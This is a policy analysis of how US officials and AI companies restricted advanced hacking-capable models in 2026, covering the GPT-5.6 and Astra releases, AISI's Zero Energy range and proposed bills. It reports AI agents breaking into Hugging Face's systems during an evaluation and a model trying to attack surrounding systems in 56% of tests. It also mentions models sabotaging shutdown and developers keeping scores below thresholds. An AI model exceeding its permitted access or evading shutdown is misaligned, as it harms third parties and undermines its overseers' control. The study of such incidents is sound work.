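This route is slow. The five removals took almost five years from the first notice, although the law calls for a review every two years. Two of the seven candidates, a weakened strain of anthrax and a virus that causes brain inflammation in horses and people, stayed on the list. But regulators who miss a deadline under this law must still complete the review, whereas nobody had a similar duty to revisit the 15 agents.

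### How much the first case decided

H5N1 influenced policy most between 2013 and 2017, when officials wrote rules focused on viruses that spread through the air between mammals. Since then, officials seem to have responded more to Covid-19, the latest alarm, than to H5N1, the first. Trump's order and the policy that followed reflect a suspicion, which scientists still dispute, that the pandemic began in a laboratory. The 2026 policy doesn't single out influenza, and its ban covers tuberculosis and crop diseases as well as bird flu.

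The seven effects have outlasted both alarms and are the best evidence in this history for a precedent ratchet. Experts drew up most of them in 2004 to decide which experiments deserved closer review. A broad category does little harm in that role, because a reviewer can still approve a safe project. Officials in 2025 and 2026 took over the wording, dropped the list of agents that had kept it narrow, and attached a ban. They might have written something just as broad themselves, but by reusing a definition with a respectable history, they avoided having to defend a new one.

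Every change of policy has also kept the review process, though in a different form. Agencies ran the reviews in 2012, universities joined them in 2014, a department panel took the hardest cases in 2017, and a new independent body is due to take over. None of these changes brought back the 2011 advice to censor the two papers, both of which appeared in 2012 and remain in print.

For AI, a review process that continues after its first case may matter more than the case itself. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is based on cyber capabilities, which are what alarmed officials about Mythos. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below that threshold, much as MERS fell outside the list of 15. If such a model caused the next scare, officials might extend their existing review process to biology before anyone had worked out what score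 would be dangerous.

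## How later AI models were treated after June 2026

The June order did not set a de facto ceiling at the level of Mythos 5. OpenAI has since released one model that officials considered comparable and two that are probably better at hacking. Officials delayed the first for about two weeks. OpenAI chose to delay the second, and it still limits what most customers can do with the second and third.

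### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. It thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it didn't expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 25 June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to start with a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies the next day.

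OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on" (quoted by the Center for American Progress). The request therefore changed what OpenAI did, whether or not the company was free to refuse.

OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but hadn't produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. Some of the 13 days may therefore have been OpenAI's choice, although Altman's remark suggests that most weren't.

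Officials justified the request by comparing GPT-5.6 with Mythos, according to The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* (2026). In effect, they used a restricted model as the reference, which is how a ceiling was supposed to form. But the comparison was weaker than it sounded. OpenAI found Sol competitive with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Sol also beat Mythos 5 in a simulated attack on a company network, according to The Decoder.

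The consulting firm Booz Allen got a very different result, scoring Claude Mythos at 80 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 46. Only Mythos could break into its test network without a stolen password. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* adds that the firm then undermined its own ranking by pairing Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th of 18, with extra software. An official could have found a test to support arguing either that GPT-5.6 was as dangerous as Mythos or that it was not.

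CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI approval (*Scoop*, 2026). The company released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

By then Fable 5 had been back on sale for eight days. If GPT-5.6 was comparable to Anthropic's models, the return of those models removed the best reason for holding it back. The timing fits the idea that approvals set precedents, as refusals do. But officials may simply have been satisfied by CAISI's results, which they didn't explain.

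### Astra and OpenAI's own threshold

OpenAI's next big model raised more serious concerns. The company rates its models for dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, whose top rating is Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them
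- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, one step above the High rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

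OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page file. The security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, found a similar jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

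OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. In August it had promised to work with government agencies on testing, but it attributed the delay to its own framework and mentioned no official request to wait. On 3 September it began a phased release to businesses (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It reserved the most advanced hacking abilities at first for a small group of testers, and then for defenders approved through the Daybreak programme.

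The new safeguards included better refusals. In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The share that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 4.8. If a successful request to Astra does less than 4.8 times as much harm as one to Sol, the average harm per attempt has fallen even though Astra is more capable. Classifiers should stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse, but real attackers may try more inventive tricks than those in the test.

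OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The company rated it Critical as well. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI added tighter safeguards before the launch and kept a more permissive version for approved security users.

| Model and launch date | Hacking ability compared with Mythos 5 | Who restricted it | For how long | Stated ground |
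|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | Comparable, according to officials | OpenAI, at the White House's request | 13 days | Cyber capabilities, while officials built a testing framework |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Probably higher | OpenAI | Several weeks' delay, then businesses first | Critical cyber rating |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Probably higher | OpenAI | Continuing limits on advanced cyber work only | Critical cyber rating |

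Companies have also held back whole models. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-6.1 release, and Google has withheld a model called Gemini 4 Argon. These decisions would be evidence of a government ceiling only if officials had asked for them, since a company may shelve a model because it is unreliable or fails the company's own safety rules. Anthropic has followed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with version 5.2 of each, and Fable 5.2 is on public sale.

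### The Zero Energy test

The best evidence that the Astra models are more capable comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. An older range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

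AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI designed it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The designers worked out in advance how intruders might get in and defended those routes. In The Last Ones, they had planted a weak route for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise", so the models had to discover a weakness the designers had missed.

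AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off and published the results on 1 December:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The samples are small, but a model that could break in only three times out of four would have about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol might have got in with more time or different prompting. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had never seen models do in its ranges. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

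The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, so an intruder could be noisy without being stopped. AISI had also misconfigured the range, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. This was roughly the access of an attacker who already had a foothold, though the models still had no login details. The mistake presumably helped all three models, so it casts less doubt on the comparison between them than on whether Astra could break in from outside. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold separately.

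AISI hasn't yet tested Mythos 5 on Zero Energy. The case that Astra is more capable depends on an indirect comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat Mythos 5 on The Last Ones and Astra beat Sol on Zero Energy. Rankings can change from one test to the next, as Booz Allen's did. If Mythos is as far ahead of Sol as Booz Allen found, it might solve Zero Energy too. OpenAI said at Astra's launch that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. OpenAI has an interest in making that claim, but Irregular's and AISI's results also suggest it is true.

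### No ceiling on models, but limits on access

Five months after the June order, OpenAI put on general sale a model that could reliably break into a network that GPT-5.6 had failed to breach. Officials had called GPT-5.6 comparable to Mythos, so the sale is hard to reconcile with a de facto ceiling at the June level. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026".

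But those results come from versions of the models that lack cyber safeguards and that ordinary customers can't buy. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for approved users. A member of the public may therefore get little more help with an attack from Astra than from a weaker model, even though the underlying model is much stronger. One could call this a ceiling on access to hacking help.

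The June order can't have created that ceiling, because companies were already limiting access. Anthropic had restricted Mythos since April. OpenAI began treating its models as High risk for cybersecurity in February and strengthened its safeguards with each later launch. The order may have made both companies stricter, but OpenAI's framework would have required stronger safeguards for a Critical model anyway.

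The forecast that a first restriction fades did better, but not for the main reason its supporters give, which is that officials will relent once other tools can do the same harm. GPT-5.6 was on general sale after 13 days, too soon for many rivals to catch up. The Decoder reports that on 70 of the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, the best models with downloadable weights trailed closed models by four or five months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap was wider on the cyber ranges. The institute also cautioned that these results don't predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

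The share of the harm that would happen anyway (*s* in the earlier notation) probably hadn't risen much by early July. Officials relented after tests and meetings, just as they had with Anthropic. Complaints may have helped too. OpenAI objected publicly that the limits kept its best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them", and protests like this make a needless block more politically damaging to officials.

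OpenAI's treatment of Astra gives some support to people who want the first restriction to bind later models. Their best proposal was to hold safeguards to a constant standard while capabilities rise, and OpenAI roughly did that. But OpenAI chose the standard and judged its own model against it. A competitor with a similar model could have chosen a weaker standard, so this approach doesn't ensure equal treatment, which was one of the main reasons for wanting a binding rule.

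A limit on releases also would not have covered one of the summer's more serious incidents. During a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to secure its infrastructure. It later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, without production safeguards. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Models can do damage during a developer's internal testing, and officials who control only public releases have no authority over that testing.

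### Whether the August framework is a licensing system

Officials still haven't published the voluntary review framework they finished in August. In October, Conner (2026) again criticized the administration in *The Many Open Questions*, pointing out that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

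AISI's testing partly answers the last of these questions. AISI, a British government body, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in the week before the launch, according to Constantin. So either the framework allows some sharing with allies before release or it didn't bind OpenAI in this case.

Conner thinks the framework completes a system of de facto licensing. In the Center for American Progress article, he argued that the export order against Anthropic works as "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost two products, and Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of the loss. OpenAI said that a short preview was the quickest way to a broad release. Both explanations can be true, because refusing a request would delay a release if officials can respond with an order.

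The White House rejects this description. After the news that GPT-5.6 had been approved for release, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the order's statement that it creates no licensing requirement, and said any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

That is a fair account of the law, but it doesn't settle what happens in practice. OpenAI had planned an open launch. When officials asked for a limited one, the company complied and waited for the tests to end. Few people would say the decision rested entirely with OpenAI. But a licensing authority can normally refuse permission, and nobody knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had gone ahead. Commerce could have sent another "is informed" letter, but it had just withdrawn the first one, and lawyers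 had raised serious doubts about its authority.

Much less evidence is available for later models. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, but it didn't say it needed their agreement to release the model. A developer can take part in a confidential process without telling anyone, so OpenAI's silence about the framework doesn't show that it skipped the process. It could have given officials the 30 days of early access described in the order, received no objection, and launched on the date it wanted. It could equally have released Astra after only informal testing.

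The public can't tell whether officials are routinely given a chance to object. If they are, the June order has left a lasting procedure, as the drug and biology histories suggest it would. If they aren't, de facto licensing may have ended with GPT-5.6. The public evidence supports only the claim that something close to licensing existed for a few weeks in June and July.

Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. Conner gives the hypothetical example of officials approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. A party could gain something from early access to a much better model, even if the lead were as short as GPT-5.6's 13-day limited preview. Without published criteria, the other party couldn't show that officials had broken the rules. Several senators have written to the administration asking for details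 of the framework.

### What companies did after their own first warnings

AI companies had made their own first determinations before the government did, and these have had more time to influence later models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections included classifiers to block dangerous answers about such weapons and tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had ruled out that level of danger for every earlier model. It could not do so for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model was that dangerous.

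OpenAI did much the same two months later. It had announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and in July it rated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic and OpenAI had begun adding protections unless they could show that a model wasn't dangerous, rather than waiting for evidence that it was. They generally applied the same protections to more capable models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 under ASL-3, and OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biology in August 2025.

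A model could still stay out of the category if tests showed it was less dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under the lighter ASL-2 rules because it tested below the threshold for stricter ones. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous in biology as it could and found that the copy still fell short of the High threshold. Cannabis researchers never had such an easy way to get an exemption. The AI developers held the models, paid for the tests and judged the results themselves, which also made it easier to reach a convenient answer.

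Neither determination limited how capable later models could be. Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing stronger models with the required safeguards, and OpenAI added two more ratings in the same way: High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and Critical for Astra in September. Astra's rating, like the first two determinations, began with an admission that the company couldn't rule out the danger. This time, OpenAI confirmed the danger within a month.

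The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, came closer to setting a ceiling. It allowed OpenAI to release only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those whose risk was high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these limits with a requirement that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and as with GPT-2, it needed nobody's permission to do so. Good safeguards could also lower a model's rating under the old rules, so the two versions differ less than they seem to. But OpenAI relaxed the limits three months before it first rated a product High, so they had not yet stopped anything.

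A government that relied on companies' own ratings would therefore get early warnings and much useful testing, but it couldn't count on a given rating always having the same consequences. The ratings seem to be more than formalities, since OpenAI delayed a valuable product because of one. It is less clear what OpenAI would do if the delay might last a year and a rival were about to launch.

### Other explanations for the lighter treatment

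The government gave Anthropic an order but only made a request of OpenAI, and its attitude to the two companies may explain this better than any change in policy. It was fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, while OpenAI had signed a contract to supply AI for classified work. If officials issued the June order mainly because they were angry with Anthropic, it was never likely to hold back OpenAI's models, and the release of those models is weak evidence of how fast a limit based on capability would fade. The public sale of Fable 5.2 is evidence against the most extreme version of this theory, in which Anthropic could never again release a powerful model.

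Astra's release is also hard to interpret because the model was both more capable than GPT-5.6 and much better at refusing dangerous requests. Officials might have accepted the release because they had stopped worrying about models at the Mythos level, or because they still worried but thought Astra's safeguards were good enough. In the second case, the June decision would have set a safeguard standard, and officials would object if a developer released an equally capable model with weaker protections.

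The three launches in the table also came from one company, under one administration, in less than six months. OpenAI learned from each launch how to handle the next, so they aren't independent tests. The first cannabis petition took more than 17 years to resolve, and officials reused the 2012 definitions of dangerous biology experiments in a ban 14 years later. A restriction on AI could similarly return after a change of president or a serious attack.

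Looking only at announced models can also give a misleading impression of how freely companies release their models. If a company decides that a model would cause trouble with the US government, it may keep the model for internal use or weaken its hacking skills before announcing it. Such decisions would be the clearest sign of a de facto ceiling, but outsiders would find them almost impossible to detect. The pace of public progress puts some limit on how many such decisions there can have been, since OpenAI went from a model that failed Zero Energy to one that solved it every time within about two months of GPT-5.6's broad release.

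A case in which officials object to a model and its developer refuses to wait would be more informative. David Sacks says this happened with Fable 5 in June. OpenAI avoided the same confrontation over GPT-5.6 by agreeing to the request, so it is still unclear whether the government would use export law a second time.

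## Writing a capability threshold that can be revised

Lutnick's letter of 12 June named two models but not the ability that made them dangerous, so other developers had to guess what it meant for their own models. A better-drafted decision would name that ability. It would also set out in advance what would end the restriction and who has to prove it, which could spare officials a stalemate like the one over cannabis.

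### The proposals in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members of each party, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, sale or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a risk is a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

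The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill's target as systems that can cause catastrophic harm. But the bill's text lets the Secretary act only after an incident, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A report that a model has a dangerous ability, like Amazon's on Fable 5, would not have been enough.

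Anthropic has also written a bill, which it circulated privately until Politico published it on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let Commerce block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control.

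None of these is close to becoming law. Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

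### Five models and three rules

An invented example helps to compare an absolute-capability test with a marginal-risk test. Suppose officials score models on a single scale of hacking ability. Five models come up for release one after another, and each time officials also score the best tools that anyone can download free. They could use any of these rules:

- Restrict every model that scores 100 or more.
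- Restrict a model only if it scores more than 25 points above the free tools.
- Restrict a model if it scores more than 25 points above the free tools, or if it scores above 180.

| Model | Score | Free tools | Gap | Line at 100 | Gap above 25 | Gap above 25 or score above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | Restrict | Release | Release |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 20 | Restrict | Release | Release |
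| 3 | 150 | 130 | 20 | Restrict | Release | Release |
| 4 | 190 | 170 | 20 | Restrict | Release | Restrict |
| 5 | 240 | 210 | 30 | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

The fixed threshold of 100 covers all five models, but it soon becomes too strict. By the third launch, anyone can download a tool that scores 130. Officials would still have to restrict a new commercial product that scored 110, even though it would be weaker than what attackers already had.

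The marginal rule restricts only Model 5. Each of the first four models adds just 20 points to what people can get elsewhere, so officials allow its release. Meanwhile, the free tools' scores rise from 80 to 210 without anyone having to decide whether a tool that scores 210 is safe for everyone to have. The releases may have caused some of this rise, since rivals can learn from a product or train their own models on its answers.

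Adding the limit at 180 also restricts Model 4, even though its gap is no bigger than the earlier ones. The rule fails once Model 5 is ready, because the free tools then score 210 and a continuing ban on Model 4 keeps customers from using something weaker than a free download. In this example, the free tools always match or overtake a model by the time the next one arrives, so a restriction delays access to that level of capability by one step at most. The delay may be well worth having if defenders use it to fix software, but because it is temporary, officials should treat 180 as a warning to prepare and not as a permanent bar.

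The marginal rule is also harder to apply fairly, because officials have to measure two scores. Suppose each score has a standard error of 5, meaning that repeated tests would typically stray from the true figure by roughly 5 points. The standard error of the gap is √(5² + 5²), or about 7. A model whose true gap is 20 has about a 24% chance of measuring above 25, and if four such models are tested, the chance that measurement error makes at least one fail is about two in three. A model with a true score of 190 has only about a 2% chance of testing below 180.

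### What counts as available

Officials who use a marginal test still have to decide which other tools to count. The FRONTIER Act covers help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". It excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's main defence in June was that Kimi K2.7 and other models could find the same flaws. That defence would probably fail under the bill's wording. A lawyer could reply that help from a free model is publicly available in the ordinary sense, and a court might have to choose between the two phrases.

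A marginal test gives very different results if its baseline leaves out other AI models. Suppose the free tools' first score of 80 reflects websites, books and ordinary software, and everything above it comes from AI. If officials compare all five models with that 80, the gaps are 20, 40, 70, 110 and 160. Four of the five exceed a 25-point allowance, and the marginal test works almost like a fixed limit.

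The exclusion stops a company from deliberately raising the baseline by publishing a strong model's weights, but it also leaves out foreign models that no American official can withdraw. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were quickly catching up with American ones, and that officials were considering whether to restrict them.

The bill compares a model with other tools only when the model is helping people. If a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, what other tools can do doesn't matter. This absolute test suits the danger, because a model that attacks people by itself is no less harmful when another model can already do the same.

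The choice of reference model can also determine whether officials restrict a new model. In the spring, David Sacks argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. Officials would have had little reason to restrict Fable 5 in June if they had compared it with GPT-5.5. Two weeks later they compared GPT-5.6 with Mythos and asked OpenAI to hold it back.

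The European Union addresses this problem in the code of practice it published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must be a model whose risks the company has already assessed and accepted, or one that was on the market before the code. A restricted model could never qualify. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no change in the new model's design or safeguards that would make it more dangerous. A company can use this comparison to speed up a release, but nobody can use it to block one.

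However, the code is least useful for the models that worry officials most. Each new frontier model usually scores higher than the last, so none of the four later models in the example would qualify for lighter testing.

AI companies have tried other ways of comparing models. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy required the company to do a full reassessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. The policy defined this as a fourfold increase in effective computing power. The reference model stayed the same until the next full assessment, so small increases added up. In the example, if Model 1 has been fully assessed and a rise of more than 45 points requires another assessment, Model 3 triggers one because it is 50 points above Model 1. If officials instead compared each model with the one just before it, no model would trigger an assessment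 until Model 5.

Companies have also written marginal tests for themselves. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the top risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to announce the change and confirm that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. The reasoning is sound for any one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

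### Numbers that someone can change

Most AI laws start with the computing power used to train a model, because officials can check it before anyone tests the model. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has extra duties, such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents, but may still sell the model.

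A mistake in that number does limited damage because there are several ways to correct for it. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests that it is just as risky as those above it. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold, subject to objections from the European Parliament or the member states.

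The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the figure at least every two years and publish the reasons for changing it or leaving it alone. The Under Secretary could raise the figure but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A model trained with that much computing power would be above the European threshold but far below the American one, so the Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, however dangerous it was.

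Obernolte and Trahan probably wanted to assure small developers that no official would extend the rules to them without a vote in Congress. The law's coverage can only shrink, which is the opposite of the precedent ratchet. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider efficiency gains, which are mostly a reason to lower the threshold.

Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule, the same wait that Congress once imposed on the limits for computer exports. The Under Secretary would first have to publish a draft and invite comments. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, though they think Congress could lawfully require approval for new models. That is a reason to put the purpose of a threshold in the statute and let officials change the number quickly.

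California was more cautious. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but requires the state's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which legislators would have to pass. The review requirement may not last, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act is meant to override.

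The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, if their operators also earn at least $500 million a year from them. As computing gets cheaper, the amount of it needed to reach $100 million grows without any decision by officials. If prices halve every two years, a system that would cost $150 million to train today will cost $75 million in two years and no longer be covered, even though its capabilities haven't changed. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and, unlike the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, could tighten them.

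All these numbers are better for choosing which models to test than for measuring danger. The number of operations used in training doesn't show how good a model's safeguards are, or whether the model is better at chemistry or poetry.

### Public criteria or secret ones

The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified, and the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Secrecy is reasonable in some respects, because attackers may learn from a published test which tasks a model does well. Developers can also train a model to do badly on tasks they have seen, or keep its capabilities just below a threshold they know.

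But nobody can follow a rule they can't read, or show that officials applied it unequally. Secret criteria are also hard to revise, because outsiders can't point out when they are out of date. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a government office holding the details of every company's most dangerous models would be a target for spies.

Officials could publish the kind of ability that concerns them, the scale used to measure it and the limit, and keep only the test questions secret, as schools do with exams. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes having independent assessors check the government's work. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the National Institute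 of Standards and Technology to publish the qualifications for trusted partners, so that a company refused early access to a model could at least find out why.

### How a restriction ends

The selective history of drugs, encryption and pathogens suggests that the rules for ending a restriction matter more than the level at which it starts. The existing law and the two House bills handle this very differently:

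| Decision | How long it lasts | Who has to act | Who may ask for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation of a model as a systemic risk | Indefinitely | The developer, to end it | The developer, after six months |
| Final order under the FRONTIER Act | 90 days, renewable | The Commerce Secretary, to keep it | The developer, at any time |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | No end date | The developer, to end it | The developer, within 48 hours, or in court within 60 days |

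Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to produce adequate evidence. A final order would end after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The Secretary would have to state in each order the conditions for ending it, and lift the order once they were met. If the developer applied to have an order lifted, the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

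Expiry dates have a mixed record. Officials usually renew a restriction when renewal takes little effort, as the DEA's temporary drug listings show. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of a new finding for each renewal is therefore more important than its 90-day expiry. The Act doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a restriction could still last for years, but officials would have to justify it again every 90 days.

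Some people think certain restrictions should never expire. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If a system could escape all human control, the existence of a similar one elsewhere would make it no safer, and a review every 90 days would give developers little except a regular chance to lobby. That argument applies to dangers that don't fade as other tools improve, but not to hacking skills, which become less of a threat as defenders patch the flaws a model can find.

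The AI Kill Switch Act would make a restriction much harder to end. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. No reply would count as a refusal. The developer could still go to court, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to review the order again. Short deadlines make sense in the first days after an accident, but six months later the developer may have fixed the fault and have no formal way to ask the Secretary to reconsider.

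In the EU, a developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and then every six months if the Commission keeps the designation. The developer must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission may decline to reassess, and the designation stays in place if nobody asks. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model it ought to designate, but only the developer can ask it to remove a designation. This imbalance probably does little harm, since the designation adds duties and doesn't ban the model. It would matter more if officials used the same procedure for a ban.

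One real advantage of putting the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence. They know how they trained the model and can test it as much as they like. But officials can get that evidence without making developers prove that a model is safe. They can require a company to hand over its results and give testers access, and still carry the burden of showing that the restriction is needed. If the company refuses, officials can count the refusal against it.

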